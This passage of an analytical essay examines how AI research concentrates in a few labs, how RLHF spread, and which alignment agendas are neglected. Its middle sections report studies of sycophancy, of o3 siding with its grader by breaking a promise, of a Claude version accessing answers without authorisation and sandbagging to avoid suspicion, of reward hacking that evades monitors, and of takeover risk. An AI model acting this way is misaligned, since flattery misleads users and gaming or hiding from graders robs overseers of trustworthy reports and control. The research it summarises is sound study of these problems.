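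Yet Tworek also admired Anthropic for its focus, saying it had done remarkable work on coding with fewer computers and a smaller team. Google's engineers complained that their lab had neglected coding, not unusual ideas. So even people unhappy with the large labs saw advantages in concentrating on one goal. A company that always keeps several approaches going may lose to one that picks a good approach early.

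Competition explains more of these changes than mergers do. ChatGPT's success led Google to combine its laboratories, and Gemini 3 later led OpenAI to concentrate on ChatGPT. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red", the term Google had used three years earlier. Only Google merged two large research groups, but all three companies shifted towards their flagships. Acemoglu's model, in which firms neglect alternatives when rivals can quickly overtake them, describes these companies well.

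March's argument about competition suggests another reason why large companies avoid risk. Variable results help a competitor that must finish first, but hurt one that mainly wants to avoid finishing near the bottom. Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis told Nolan that Google can profit from AI through search, cloud services and its own chips without having the best model. OpenAI had 800 million users to keep. A start-up with no customers has less to lose, and its investors usually want an exceptional result.

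### Where the departing researchers went

Several people who left large labs have started companies and raised enough money to work on their own ideas. Investors call these companies neolabs. Five of them show how widely their funding and methods vary, though Flapping Airplanes is included for its approach rather than for where its founders used to work.

| Company | Reported funding | Main idea | Departure from large language models |
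|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | Agents that automate research and engineering | None announced |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | World models trained mainly on visual data | Large |
| Core Automation | Seeking up to $500 million | New learning algorithms and network designs | Large, if it succeeds |
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million | Learning from far less data | Potentially very large |
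| Adaption Labs | $50 million | Models that adapt cheaply to each task | Unclear |

AMI Labs, LeCun's company, makes the clearest break from language models. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that investors valued it at $3.5 billion, excluding the new funding, when it was less than three months old. In a statement quoted by Singapore's Economic Development Board, the company said its world models would plan sequences of actions under real-world constraints. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes the aim as understanding the physical world as a child or an animal does. Such a system would have a different task and different data from a language model, although it would still be a neural network.

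Discovery Loop has raised slightly more than AMI but has not announced a comparable break. Dean, Ghemawat, Vinyals and Le founded it to build AI for machine learning, science and engineering. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) reports that the company has 43 people and has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which agents try to improve its models and infrastructure. Dean also estimates that his staff are each at least ten times as productive as people he has seen elsewhere, but does not say which measures he used. Agents that write and test code are currently the strongest use of language models, and OpenAI plans a very similar automated researcher, so Discovery Loop looks like a new organisation pursuing a goal that the frontier labs share.

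Tworek's company, Core Automation, aims to do both. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, it is developing learning algorithms beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, along with network designs meant to scale better than the Transformer. It also aims to become the world's most automated AI lab, starting by automating its own research. Axios (2026) found a filing in which the company sought up to $500 million, and reported that it had hired from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

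If today's language models do much of Core Automation's research, they may affect which alternatives it finds. Earlier simulations suggested that scientists who all follow the same AI advice explore fewer options. But agents could cheaply test hundreds of unusual designs that no manager would have paid a person to try.

Flapping Airplanes may depart furthest from current methods. According to The Decoder, the company wants systems that learn without consuming half the internet, and it might replace gradient descent, the gradual adjustment that trains nearly all modern neural networks. The company estimates that people learn from 100,000 to 1,000,000 times less data than current models do. A better method could therefore be very valuable, but the size of the gap doesn't show that anyone knows how to close it.

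Sara Hooker, who described the hardware lottery and co-founded Adaption Labs, told Fortune (2026) that most labs would not quadruple the size of their models each year because the current design was reaching saturation. Her company wants models that adapt more easily and cheaply to the task at hand. That could mean a new architecture or better ways to adjust existing language models. Even if she is right about size, labs have other ways to improve their models.

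Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. They want agents that keep learning from their own experience. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new overwrites the weights that a network's older skills depended on. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* quotes Sutton calling the problem "totally curable" with ideas behind their continual backpropagation algorithm. Oak Lab therefore departs from training on human text but keeps a version of backpropagation, which made neural networks practical in the 1980s.

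### Do the new companies restore variety?

Departures restore some research diversity. LeCun and Tworek now lead work that their former employers would not support on the scale they wanted, and they could leave because money was available elsewhere. Concentrating researchers in large labs therefore does less damage when people whose ideas are rejected can find other funders.

But the number of new companies and the money they have raised make research look more varied than it is. Discovery Loop, AMI Labs, Flapping Airplanes and Adaption Labs have together raised about $2.46 billion. Nearly half of that went to Discovery Loop, which has not said it will replace language models.

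The investors also favour people the field already admires. Dean led Google's AI research for years, and LeCun helped invent the methods that most of the industry uses. Vinyals, Le and Ilya Sutskever wrote a 2014 paper that Cai credits with establishing the value of pretraining on more data. These people may have excellent ideas, but they learned much of what they know from the programme they left. A little-known researcher with a more unusual proposal would find it harder to raise a billion dollars.

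Some lesser-known researchers do manage to start companies. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) describes how Louis Castricato quit his studies at Brown University to found the world-model company Overworld. He had spent eight years on language models and felt that only applied work was left. That judgement looks premature after the advances of late 2026, but the field can still benefit from his decision. In Kitcher's model, the value of leaving a crowded method does not depend on whether the researcher's reasons were good.

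A departure can also make the old lab more uniform. Meta lost a famous critic of language models, and OpenAI lost Tworek. In March's simulation, an organisation improves by learning from members who disagree with it, so losing them slows its learning even if the field keeps their ideas. Recruits could replace that disagreement, but those from other frontier labs already know and mostly accept the lab's methods. Shazeer, for example, moved from Google's language model programme to OpenAI's.

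New companies face the same problem from the start. Dean wants to hire people who can work on many kinds of problem but also "believe deeply in our mission". Such people probably cooperate easily, but March's warning about choosing recruits who already agree applies to new companies as much as to Google. It would matter more whether Dean's colleagues disagree about methods, which they can do while sharing a mission.

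Many of the new companies also depend on the large firms for computing power or money. Alphabet has invested in Discovery Loop, which gets its computing capacity from Google's cloud division. GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm, helped fund Flapping Airplanes. Nvidia, whose processors suit the current approach well, has invested in AMI. LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, who both lead efforts to build world models, have also invested in Discovery Loop.

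The companies can still think differently despite these ties. Alphabet may find it easier to fund exploratory research outside Google, where it does not have to compete with Gemini for staff and computers each quarter. Dean told The New York Times that Discovery Loop might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, which would be harder at a public company. A supplier's influence would become a problem if a start-up needed chips that its investors did not make, or wanted to pursue work that threatened the investors' main business.

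Independence can also be short-lived. Li founded World Labs in 2024 to build models of three-dimensional space. In September 2026, World Labs (2026) announced that it had agreed to join the chipmaker AMD. The purchase is due to close by the end of the year. Li will become AMD's chief scientist and continue to lead the team with her co-founders' help. World Labs said it was joining AMD because it needed to grow and get closer to the hardware.

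AMD's situation differs from Google's because AMD sells processors and has no ChatGPT or Gemini to protect. It may have good commercial reasons to support world models, since a successful alternative to language models could create demand for different chips. An approach that never suited existing hardware might even get hardware designed for it. But AMD's managers will now decide how much money and computing power the team receives, and they could change their minds.

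AMI and Core Automation will face similar pressure when they need more money. If world models or continual learning take longer than investors expect, the quickest source of revenue would be a product built on another company's language model. Their spending over the next few years will be better evidence of research variety than their founding statements, particularly if they keep funding the original idea after a disappointing result.

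## The adoption of human-feedback training across labs

The new companies differ from the frontier labs mainly in how they hope to make AI more capable. Nearly every lab has relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or a closely related method, to make its models helpful and well behaved. RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that score highly according to a second model, which has been trained to predict human preferences. Because RLHF is so common, switching to another company's model would offer little protection against a flaw in the method.

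### How human feedback trains a model

After pretraining, a language model can continue a text but has no particular tendency to help the user. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with raters picking the better of two answers to the same request. This is easier than writing a perfect answer, and people do it more consistently than they score answers out of ten.

The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score. If r_w is the score of the answer the rater picked and r_l the score of the other one, training reduces

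−log σ(r_w − r_l)

Here σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that a rater will pick the first answer. When the scores are equal, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the answer the rater picks scores 1 point higher than the other, the prediction is 73% and the loss is 0.31, but if it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31.

In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The developers maximise

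average reward − β × *D*

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. The number β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the model may learn to produce strange text that the reward model scores highly but no person would want.

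Suppose a user asks about a mediocre business plan, and the model can either praise it or point out its main weakness. Raters prefer the praise 73% of the time, so the reward model scores it 1 point higher than the criticism. The starting model is equally likely to give either answer, and β is 0.5. If the criticism has a reward of 0, a model that still praises the plan 50% of the time gets a total of 0.50, and one that always praises it gets 0.65. A model that praises it 88% of the time gets the highest possible total, 0.72.

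In general, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(gap/β), which here is e², or about 7.4. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.25 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% |

With β at 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. At lower values it exaggerates their preference, and at low enough values it almost never gives the frank answer, which more than a quarter of them chose. A more accurate reward model would not help, because the one in this example already predicts the raters perfectly.

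### From a simulated backflip to ChatGPT

The modern method comes from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), whose six authors came from OpenAI and DeepMind. They asked people to compare short clips of simulated robots and video games, and used about 900 comparisons to teach one of the robots to do a backflip. Human judgement was cheap, since 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the American minimum wage.

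*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), from DeepMind, proposed learned rewards as a general way to make AI systems do what their users intend. OpenAI adopted that aim for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of the task.

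Anthropic and DeepMind trained conversational models with human feedback in 2022, and that November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was also trained with human feedback. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons of model responses for Llama 2 in 2023. DeepSeek used learned preference scores in the final stage of training its reasoning model R1.

The method spread between labs through people as well as papers, and OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic have each employed at least one of its six inventors. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown helped found Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and in 2024 to Anthropic. Shane Legg stayed at DeepMind, which he co-founded. Paul Christiano led alignment at OpenAI, later ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and recently joined OpenAI's board, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.

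That probably saved Anthropic time, but Meta and DeepSeek had none of the six and adopted the method anyway. The recipe was public, and any company could test whether its own users liked the results. Concentration is therefore not needed to explain why the method spread. It may explain more about unpublished details, such as how to instruct raters. Testing that would require comparing the labs' internal documents from before and after particular people arrived.

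### Changing the judge

Labs have since altered most parts of the original procedure:

| Method | What judges the answers | What the model is trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Original RLHF | Human raters | Scores from a reward model fitted to the raters' choices |
| Constitutional AI | A language model applying written principles | Scores from a reward model fitted partly to that model's choices |
| Direct preference optimisation | Human raters or a language model | The choices themselves |
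| Deliberative alignment | A language model that can read a written policy | That model's scores |

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022. In this method, a model first criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. A language model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, replacing human raters on questions of harm. In the original version, people still judged helpfulness. Written principles are easier to inspect than the preferences of thousands of raters, and they can explicitly forbid flattery. But the judging model learned many of its preferences from people, so it may apply such a rule badly.

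Direct preference optimisation, which Stanford researchers published in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It treats β times the change in the logarithm of an answer's probability as that answer's reward, and adjusts the language model until these implied rewards predict the raters' choices. In the business-plan example, the odds of praise must again rise by a factor of e², so the trained model flatters 88% of the time. The method is simpler than RLHF and requires less computation, but it is designed to produce the same result from the same comparisons.

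In 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, which teaches a reasoning model the text of a safety policy so that the model can work out how the policy applies before it answers. A judge with access to the policy scores the answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning from this judge because rewarding it might teach the model to write reasoning that merely looks good.

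OpenAI and Anthropic developed noticeably different variants of human-feedback training, even though many people have worked at both. Every variant still pushes the model towards whatever a judge prefers. A better-informed judge can correct a known bias, but none of the variants helps when the judge cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

### Flattery in several companies' models

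Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found it in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They also found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants in the team's experiments rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again. A company that trains on such ratings, or follows what brings customers back, has a reason to make its models sycophantic even if it doesn't copy other labs.

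In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made GPT-4o so flattering that it withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. This is good evidence that feedback can cause sycophancy, because the model's behaviour changed after OpenAI changed the reward. It also suggests that a company can reduce sycophancy quickly once it notices the problem.

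Sycophancy also has causes other than human feedback. An Anthropic team reported in 2022 that larger models were more sycophantic even before RLHF, presumably because people often agree with one another in the text that models learn from. Labs that pretrain on similar text may therefore produce similarly sycophantic models, however they train them afterwards.

Models can also acquire traits from other models. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, which often come from an earlier "teacher" model. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied three unwelcome traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had received only this kind of training. Two of the traits, confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test, came largely from the teacher. For some small sets of requests, replacing the teacher's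 answers with another model's removed the trait, but deleting the requests did not. The other models in the comparison did not have these traits, so some flaws stay within one company's family of models. A lab that trained on a competitor's answers might give its own model the same flaws.

### Models that side with their grader

A sycophantic model pleases the user, while a reward-seeking model acts on what it has learned about whoever or whatever scores it, even against the wishes of its users and developers. Both are hard to distinguish from good behaviour because a grader normally rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception.

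Researchers generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task, whereas OpenAI's leaders value honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers didn't put this information in the model's instructions, which would have been simpler, because a capable model might have recognised a test and behaved accordingly. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

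The team tried this on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run aimed at capability with no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, as if completion was what counted. Documents saying that the grader valued honesty made it honest, even though they also said that OpenAI's leaders preferred completion. Tests with harmless choices of programming style gave a similar result. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or OpenAI's leaders as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tasks than in others. Its choices changed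 little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

Other models show signs of the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. A version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. These observations come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the companies, but they make it unlikely that only one lab has the problem.

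The o3 result does not describe the model that OpenAI released, which had safety training. It also comes from programming tasks with an automated grader, not from human ratings, so the problem extends beyond RLHF to reinforcement learning in general. The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning for the effect to develop, or o3 may be unusual. Repeating the test on unreleased versions of Claude and Gemini would show which, but only Anthropic and Google can allow that.

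### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of its attempts at a task. These attempts score better, so a round of training makes each of them 1.5 times as likely, and their share rises to 15%. The rise of five percentage points equals the covariance between whether an attempt includes this reasoning and the factor by which training changes the attempt's probability. Biologists use the same calculation, the Price equation, to study natural selection.

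*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) estimates this covariance from samples of a model's answers and compares it with the change that follows. One trait it tracks is how much wrong hints influence the model, across training runs that vary in how often the hints are right. When most hints are right, following them improves the score, and training may strengthen a habit that later leads the model to accept a user's mistake.

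Teun van der Weij and six colleagues developed a related framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. As a simplified example, suppose each successful round makes a strategy 10% more common, and a model starts with a specific trick for each task and, a thousand times more rarely, a habit of working out what the grader rewards. After 100 rounds on one task, both have grown equally, so the habit is still a thousand times rarer. If developers divide the 100 rounds among ten tasks, each trick grows for only ten rounds, but the habit grows for all 100 and ends up about five times as common as any one trick.

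*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same hypothesis with a toy mathematical model in which even a very rare habit of reward-seeking comes to dominate if the training is varied enough.

However, sincerely trying to do what the user wants also works on every task, so varied training should strengthen that habit too. The two habits lead to different behavior only where the grader rewards something the user would reject. I think the danger depends less on variety than on how often graders are wrong and whether their errors follow a pattern that a model can learn. Every lab that expands this kind of training needs to know both. Seven people from OpenAI, Anthropic, and the safety groups Apollo and Redwood Research wrote the framework.

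### An inventor's warning

In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of a high risk that AI systems would take control from people within three years. He called the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continued at full speed, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton regard RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it teaches a model to earn high scores rather than to help people for its own sake. Christiano also said that models already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026).

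His forecast is an expert judgement that rests on much more than RLHF, including how soon AI will surpass people and whether companies could slow down in time. He told Patel that better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but he gave no single current approach more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

The warning counts against groupthink as an explanation for RLHF's popularity. One of the method's inventors, who sits on OpenAI's board, has publicly described its central weakness. Labs that still use RLHF know about the objection. They may continue because they have nothing better, or because they would lose customers if they alone stopped.

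### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

A shared training method matters more if the resulting models make similar mistakes, and two papers at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found that language models often do. Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models and reported that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models chose among the wrong answers at random, they would match a third of the time on questions with four options. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues, using a measure that adjusts for each model's accuracy, also found that mistakes grew more alike as models became more capable.

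*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenges how both papers set the level of agreement to expect. If two independent models are each right 80% of the time, they should both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of questions. But suppose half the questions are easy enough that both models always get them right, and each model has a 60% chance of being right on the rest. Agreement is then 100% on the easy half and 52% on the hard half, or 76% overall, although neither model influences the other.

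When Jo and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each question and the appeal of each wrong option, the apparent similarity between models shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Their data covered 72 models on one leaderboard and 451, mostly open, on another.

Jo and colleagues also found a problem with their correction for question difficulty. Difficulty has to be estimated from the models' answers, so a mistake that all the models share looks like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the similarity seemed to vanish, and it reappeared as they added models from other developers. Models can therefore look independent because they are all alike. For the 72 models, they could not tell whether shared mistakes came from similarity between the models or from hard questions. Some similarity remained among the open models, and it followed shared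 developers and model families more than subjects such as mathematics or reading.

A study of whether companies have made their models alike should exclude agreement that comes from hard questions, but someone using one model to check another's work should include it. If the first model gets 10% of answers wrong and the checker independently misses 10% of errors, 1% of answers will be undetected errors. If the two models tend to fail on the same difficult cases, with a correlation of 0.5 between their failures, the figure is 5.5%, whatever made those cases difficult.

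None of this is direct evidence about RLHF. Most of the questions were multiple-choice exam questions, on which models may share errors because they were pretrained on the same text. A more useful study would compare models' errors before and after human-feedback training to see whether they become more alike.

### The case for a shared method

Labs had good reason to adopt RLHF. Human raters preferred answers from InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, to those from a model with more than 100 times as many parameters and to those from models trained only to imitate answers written by people. This improvement is enough to explain the method's spread without herding.

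A weakness of this comparison is that raters judged a model trained on raters' choices. OpenAI found that people who had supplied none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT, so the preference was not peculiar to the original group. But if most people like confident or flattering answers, a model trained to give them would do better with new raters too. RLHF clearly works as a way of making models that people like, but the evidence that it makes models honest is weaker.

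When labs share a training method, they can also use each other's fixes. Meta trained Llama 3 with direct preference optimisation, which came from Stanford. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that recent models from both Anthropic and OpenAI engage in reward hacking, earning a high score by cheating at the task. Penalising the cheating that a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Their alternative, GRAFT, directs what the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. In tests on small models with simple monitors, this also removed cheating that the monitors had not detected. The team published its code, and any lab that trains in the usual way could try GRAFT.

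Sharing a fix reduces risk, but it also makes labs more likely to fail together. Suppose five labs each use a monitor with a 20% chance of missing some dangerous kind of cheating. If the monitors fail independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one lab misses it and a 0.03% chance that all five do. If the labs all use the same monitor, both chances are 20%. A shared monitor is safer if a single flawed system could cause a catastrophe, but separate monitors are safer if sound systems could detect and contain a flawed system. If the shared monitor is better than any lab could build alone, both chances fall below 20%, but the chance that all five labs miss the same cheating stays far above 0.03% unless the monitor is nearly perfect.

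## Which alignment research the labs do and which they leave out

A flaw in human-feedback training would do less damage if another method were ready. Whether one is ready depends partly on how the field divides its people among alignment research agendas. Counts of papers and staff show that most of the effort goes into adjusting, testing and examining language models, while some agendas have only a handful of people working on them full time.

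### What the labs publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorts them into 11 categories. Of these papers, 31 were about better ways of using human feedback and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, which means trying to work out what a network is computing internally. Another ten were about robustness, meaning reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs, and nine were about tests for dangerous properties.

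The other seven categories had 11 papers in total. Two of them had none: multi-agent safety, which concerns what happens when several AI systems interact, and techniques for controlling models that their developers do not trust.

The count leaves out unpublished work. A company may keep robustness research secret because attackers could use it, or may not write up a method it considers routine. The count also gives minor and major papers equal weight, and includes each paper in only one category, even if it fits several.

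### Who works on what

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers about 70 agendas in the year to November 2025 and estimates how many people worked full-time on most of them:

| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | More than 500 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 |
| Tests of what models can do | 100 or more |
| Attacks on models to find their weaknesses | 100 or more |
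| Guaranteed-safe AI | 10–100 |
| Multi-agent safety (theory and tools) | 20–25 |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1–5 |

The review uses "iterative alignment" to mean repeatedly adjusting a model until its outputs improve, as RLHF does. The figures are rough, since Arb's researchers spent about two hours on each entry and say they are not specialists in most of the subjects. Some people work on several agendas, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. A reader also found invented paper titles in one entry, which Arb corrected.

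*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts only about 600 people in technical AI safety, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. Commenters thought the figures for the labs were too low, and the author agreed that they might be. But much of the gap between this count and Arb's probably comes from what each source counts as safety research. Arb includes the labs' post-training teams, which make models both more useful and better behaved. The labs employ a large share of the field if that work counts, and perhaps a sixth if it doesn't.

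### Four agendas with few workers

Researchers in agent foundations use mathematics and philosophy to study what it means for a system to have goals, and what would keep those goals stable if the system redesigned itself. Supporters of this work hope to learn which designs cannot be safe, before anyone builds them. The field growth analysis lists three active groups with eight people in total.

Researchers who want formal guarantees would have an AI system produce a plan or program along with a proof that it meets a written safety specification. A gatekeeper could then block any action that lacked a proof. It is hard to write the specification and to build an accurate model of the world that the proof can rely on. Nobody knows how to write "do not manipulate people" as precisely as engineers can list the positions a robot arm must never reach.

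AI systems that behave well alone may collude or compete in harmful ways when many of them interact. Researchers in multi-agent safety would use game theory and simulated societies to predict such outcomes and design rules that prevent them.

The brain-inspired agenda is mainly the work of Steven Byrnes, who thinks human kindness depends partly on innate brain circuits. If researchers understood those circuits, they might be able to give a future AI system rewards that produce something similar. Byrnes expects that system to learn in a way nobody has invented yet, so the work would do little to help a lab improve its current language models.

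Yoshua Bengio has made a related proposal for Scientist AI, a system that would predict and explain things without pursuing goals of its own. It could check the actions that other AI systems propose.

The field's research agendas also cover some problems more than others. The website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 24 agendas that could help with the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that could help with corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. A problem with six agendas could still have more people working on it than one with 24.

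### What a company gains from safety research

Labs have commercial reasons to prefer some kinds of alignment research. Delaney and colleagues considered how each kind would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Human-feedback training helps with all three, because it makes a chatbot much more helpful and less likely to insult people or explain how to commit a crime.

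The three labs published only three papers on power-seeking, in which a system acquires money or influence as a means to other goals. Reducing power-seeking may conflict with making useful products. An agent that manages a supply chain, for example, has to plan ahead and pursue its targets persistently, and a method that weakened those tendencies might make it safer but less valuable.

Commercial interests explain interpretability research less well. Most customers cannot see its results, and better tools might encourage governments to demand explanations that companies would find expensive to provide. It could help engineers improve models, but only indirectly. It was still the second-largest category, and most of the papers came from Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain this better than its commercial interests do. If so, one employer's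 preferences helped an unusual line of research grow.

Delaney and colleagues also named three subjects that labs seemed unlikely to get much more incentive to study: model organisms of misalignment (deliberately flawed models that researchers build to study the flaw), multi-agent safety, and safety by design, which includes formal guarantees.

By late 2025, the forecast already looked wrong about model organisms. Arb Research lists OpenAI's work on how training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in general, and Anthropic's tests of lie detection on a range of dishonest models. Google DeepMind helped fund multi-agent research. The forecast looked more accurate for guaranteed-safe AI, where Arb names no frontier lab as a funder. Labs had also begun to study the control of untrusted models, the other category with no papers in 2024.

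Commercial incentives therefore influence the labs' choices without fixing them, and they would do so however many labs there were.

### Research that needs a lab's models

Access to frontier models is more closely tied to concentration. For example, the experiment that found reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 used versions of the model from partway through a training run, which OpenAI had to provide.

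Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* points out that less than a decade ago, training a language model took only a handful of graphics processors, which a university could afford. Today, anyone who wants to study how the newest models learn usually has to join a lab or find collaborators there. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in 2026, mapped collaborations in AI safety and found that individual researchers with both academic and industry credentials link universities with companies.

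But lack of access does not explain the pattern of neglect. Agent foundations is neglected even though it needs no frontier model and much of it needs no computer. If anything, researchers shut out of the labs should find it more attractive. Interpretability does not require the largest models either, since outsiders can examine open-weight models directly, and it has attracted many people both inside and outside the labs.

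Access may still have an indirect effect. A student who expects to apply for a job at a lab has good reason to learn to run experiments on language models, since four years spent on the mathematics of goals would be harder to explain in an interview.

### A few large funders

Outside the companies, Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is an especially important philanthropic funder. Arb's review, which Coefficient Giving paid for, names it as a supporter of more than 20 of the agendas covered. When one organisation supports so much of a field, researchers may shape their proposals to suit it, and a mistake by a few of its staff could leave a good idea unfunded.

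Coefficient Giving spreads its support more widely than ARPA did in the 1960s. One of its calls for proposals offered $40 million across 21 research areas, and it has funded work on guaranteed-safe AI, multi-agent tools and a mathematical agenda that about three people work on.

Other funders also support unusual work. The Astera Institute pays for Byrnes's research, and the British government agency ARIA funds work on formal guarantees. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund support multi-agent safety. Arb did not total each funder's spending, so readers cannot tell from its lists whether a neglected agenda receives substantial or only token funding. Coefficient Giving and the other large funders could answer that by publishing their spending by agenda and the amounts applicants requested.

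A field with few funders is also vulnerable if one of them collapses. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, gave large sums to organisations worried about catastrophic risks from AI. It closed within a year, when Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt. A research agenda that relied on the fund could have shrunk regardless of its merits.

### Learning the field from friends

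Many people enter AI safety through a community that gives them a reading list, career advice and, later, colleagues. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical path, in which a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows discussions on online forums and takes a job at a company building language models. Ahmed and colleagues call this an "epistemic community", meaning that its members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They describe how career advising, forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions sustain it.

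Training programmes add to these ties. MATS, one of the best known, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers as mentors, and has an estimated 20 full-time staff according to the field growth analysis. Newcomers usually start on the kind of problem their mentor studies. If most mentors study language models, the newcomers will too, and some will later become mentors themselves. The mix of research agendas could then stay much the same for years, even if nobody had compared the alternatives.

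This explanation is plausible, but the study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describes a culture and does not measure how it affects what people choose to study. The same community also produced most of the neglected agendas. Much of the work on agent foundations, brain-inspired safety and several smaller theoretical programmes appears on the community's forums, where people without university posts can find readers. Close contact has protected some unpopular ideas here, as it did in the small Canadian group that kept neural network research going.

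Programme organisers could test the effect on newcomers by asking applicants which agenda they favour before matching them with mentors, then asking again two years later. Applicants who narrowly missed selection would make a useful comparison group.

### Safety research outside this community

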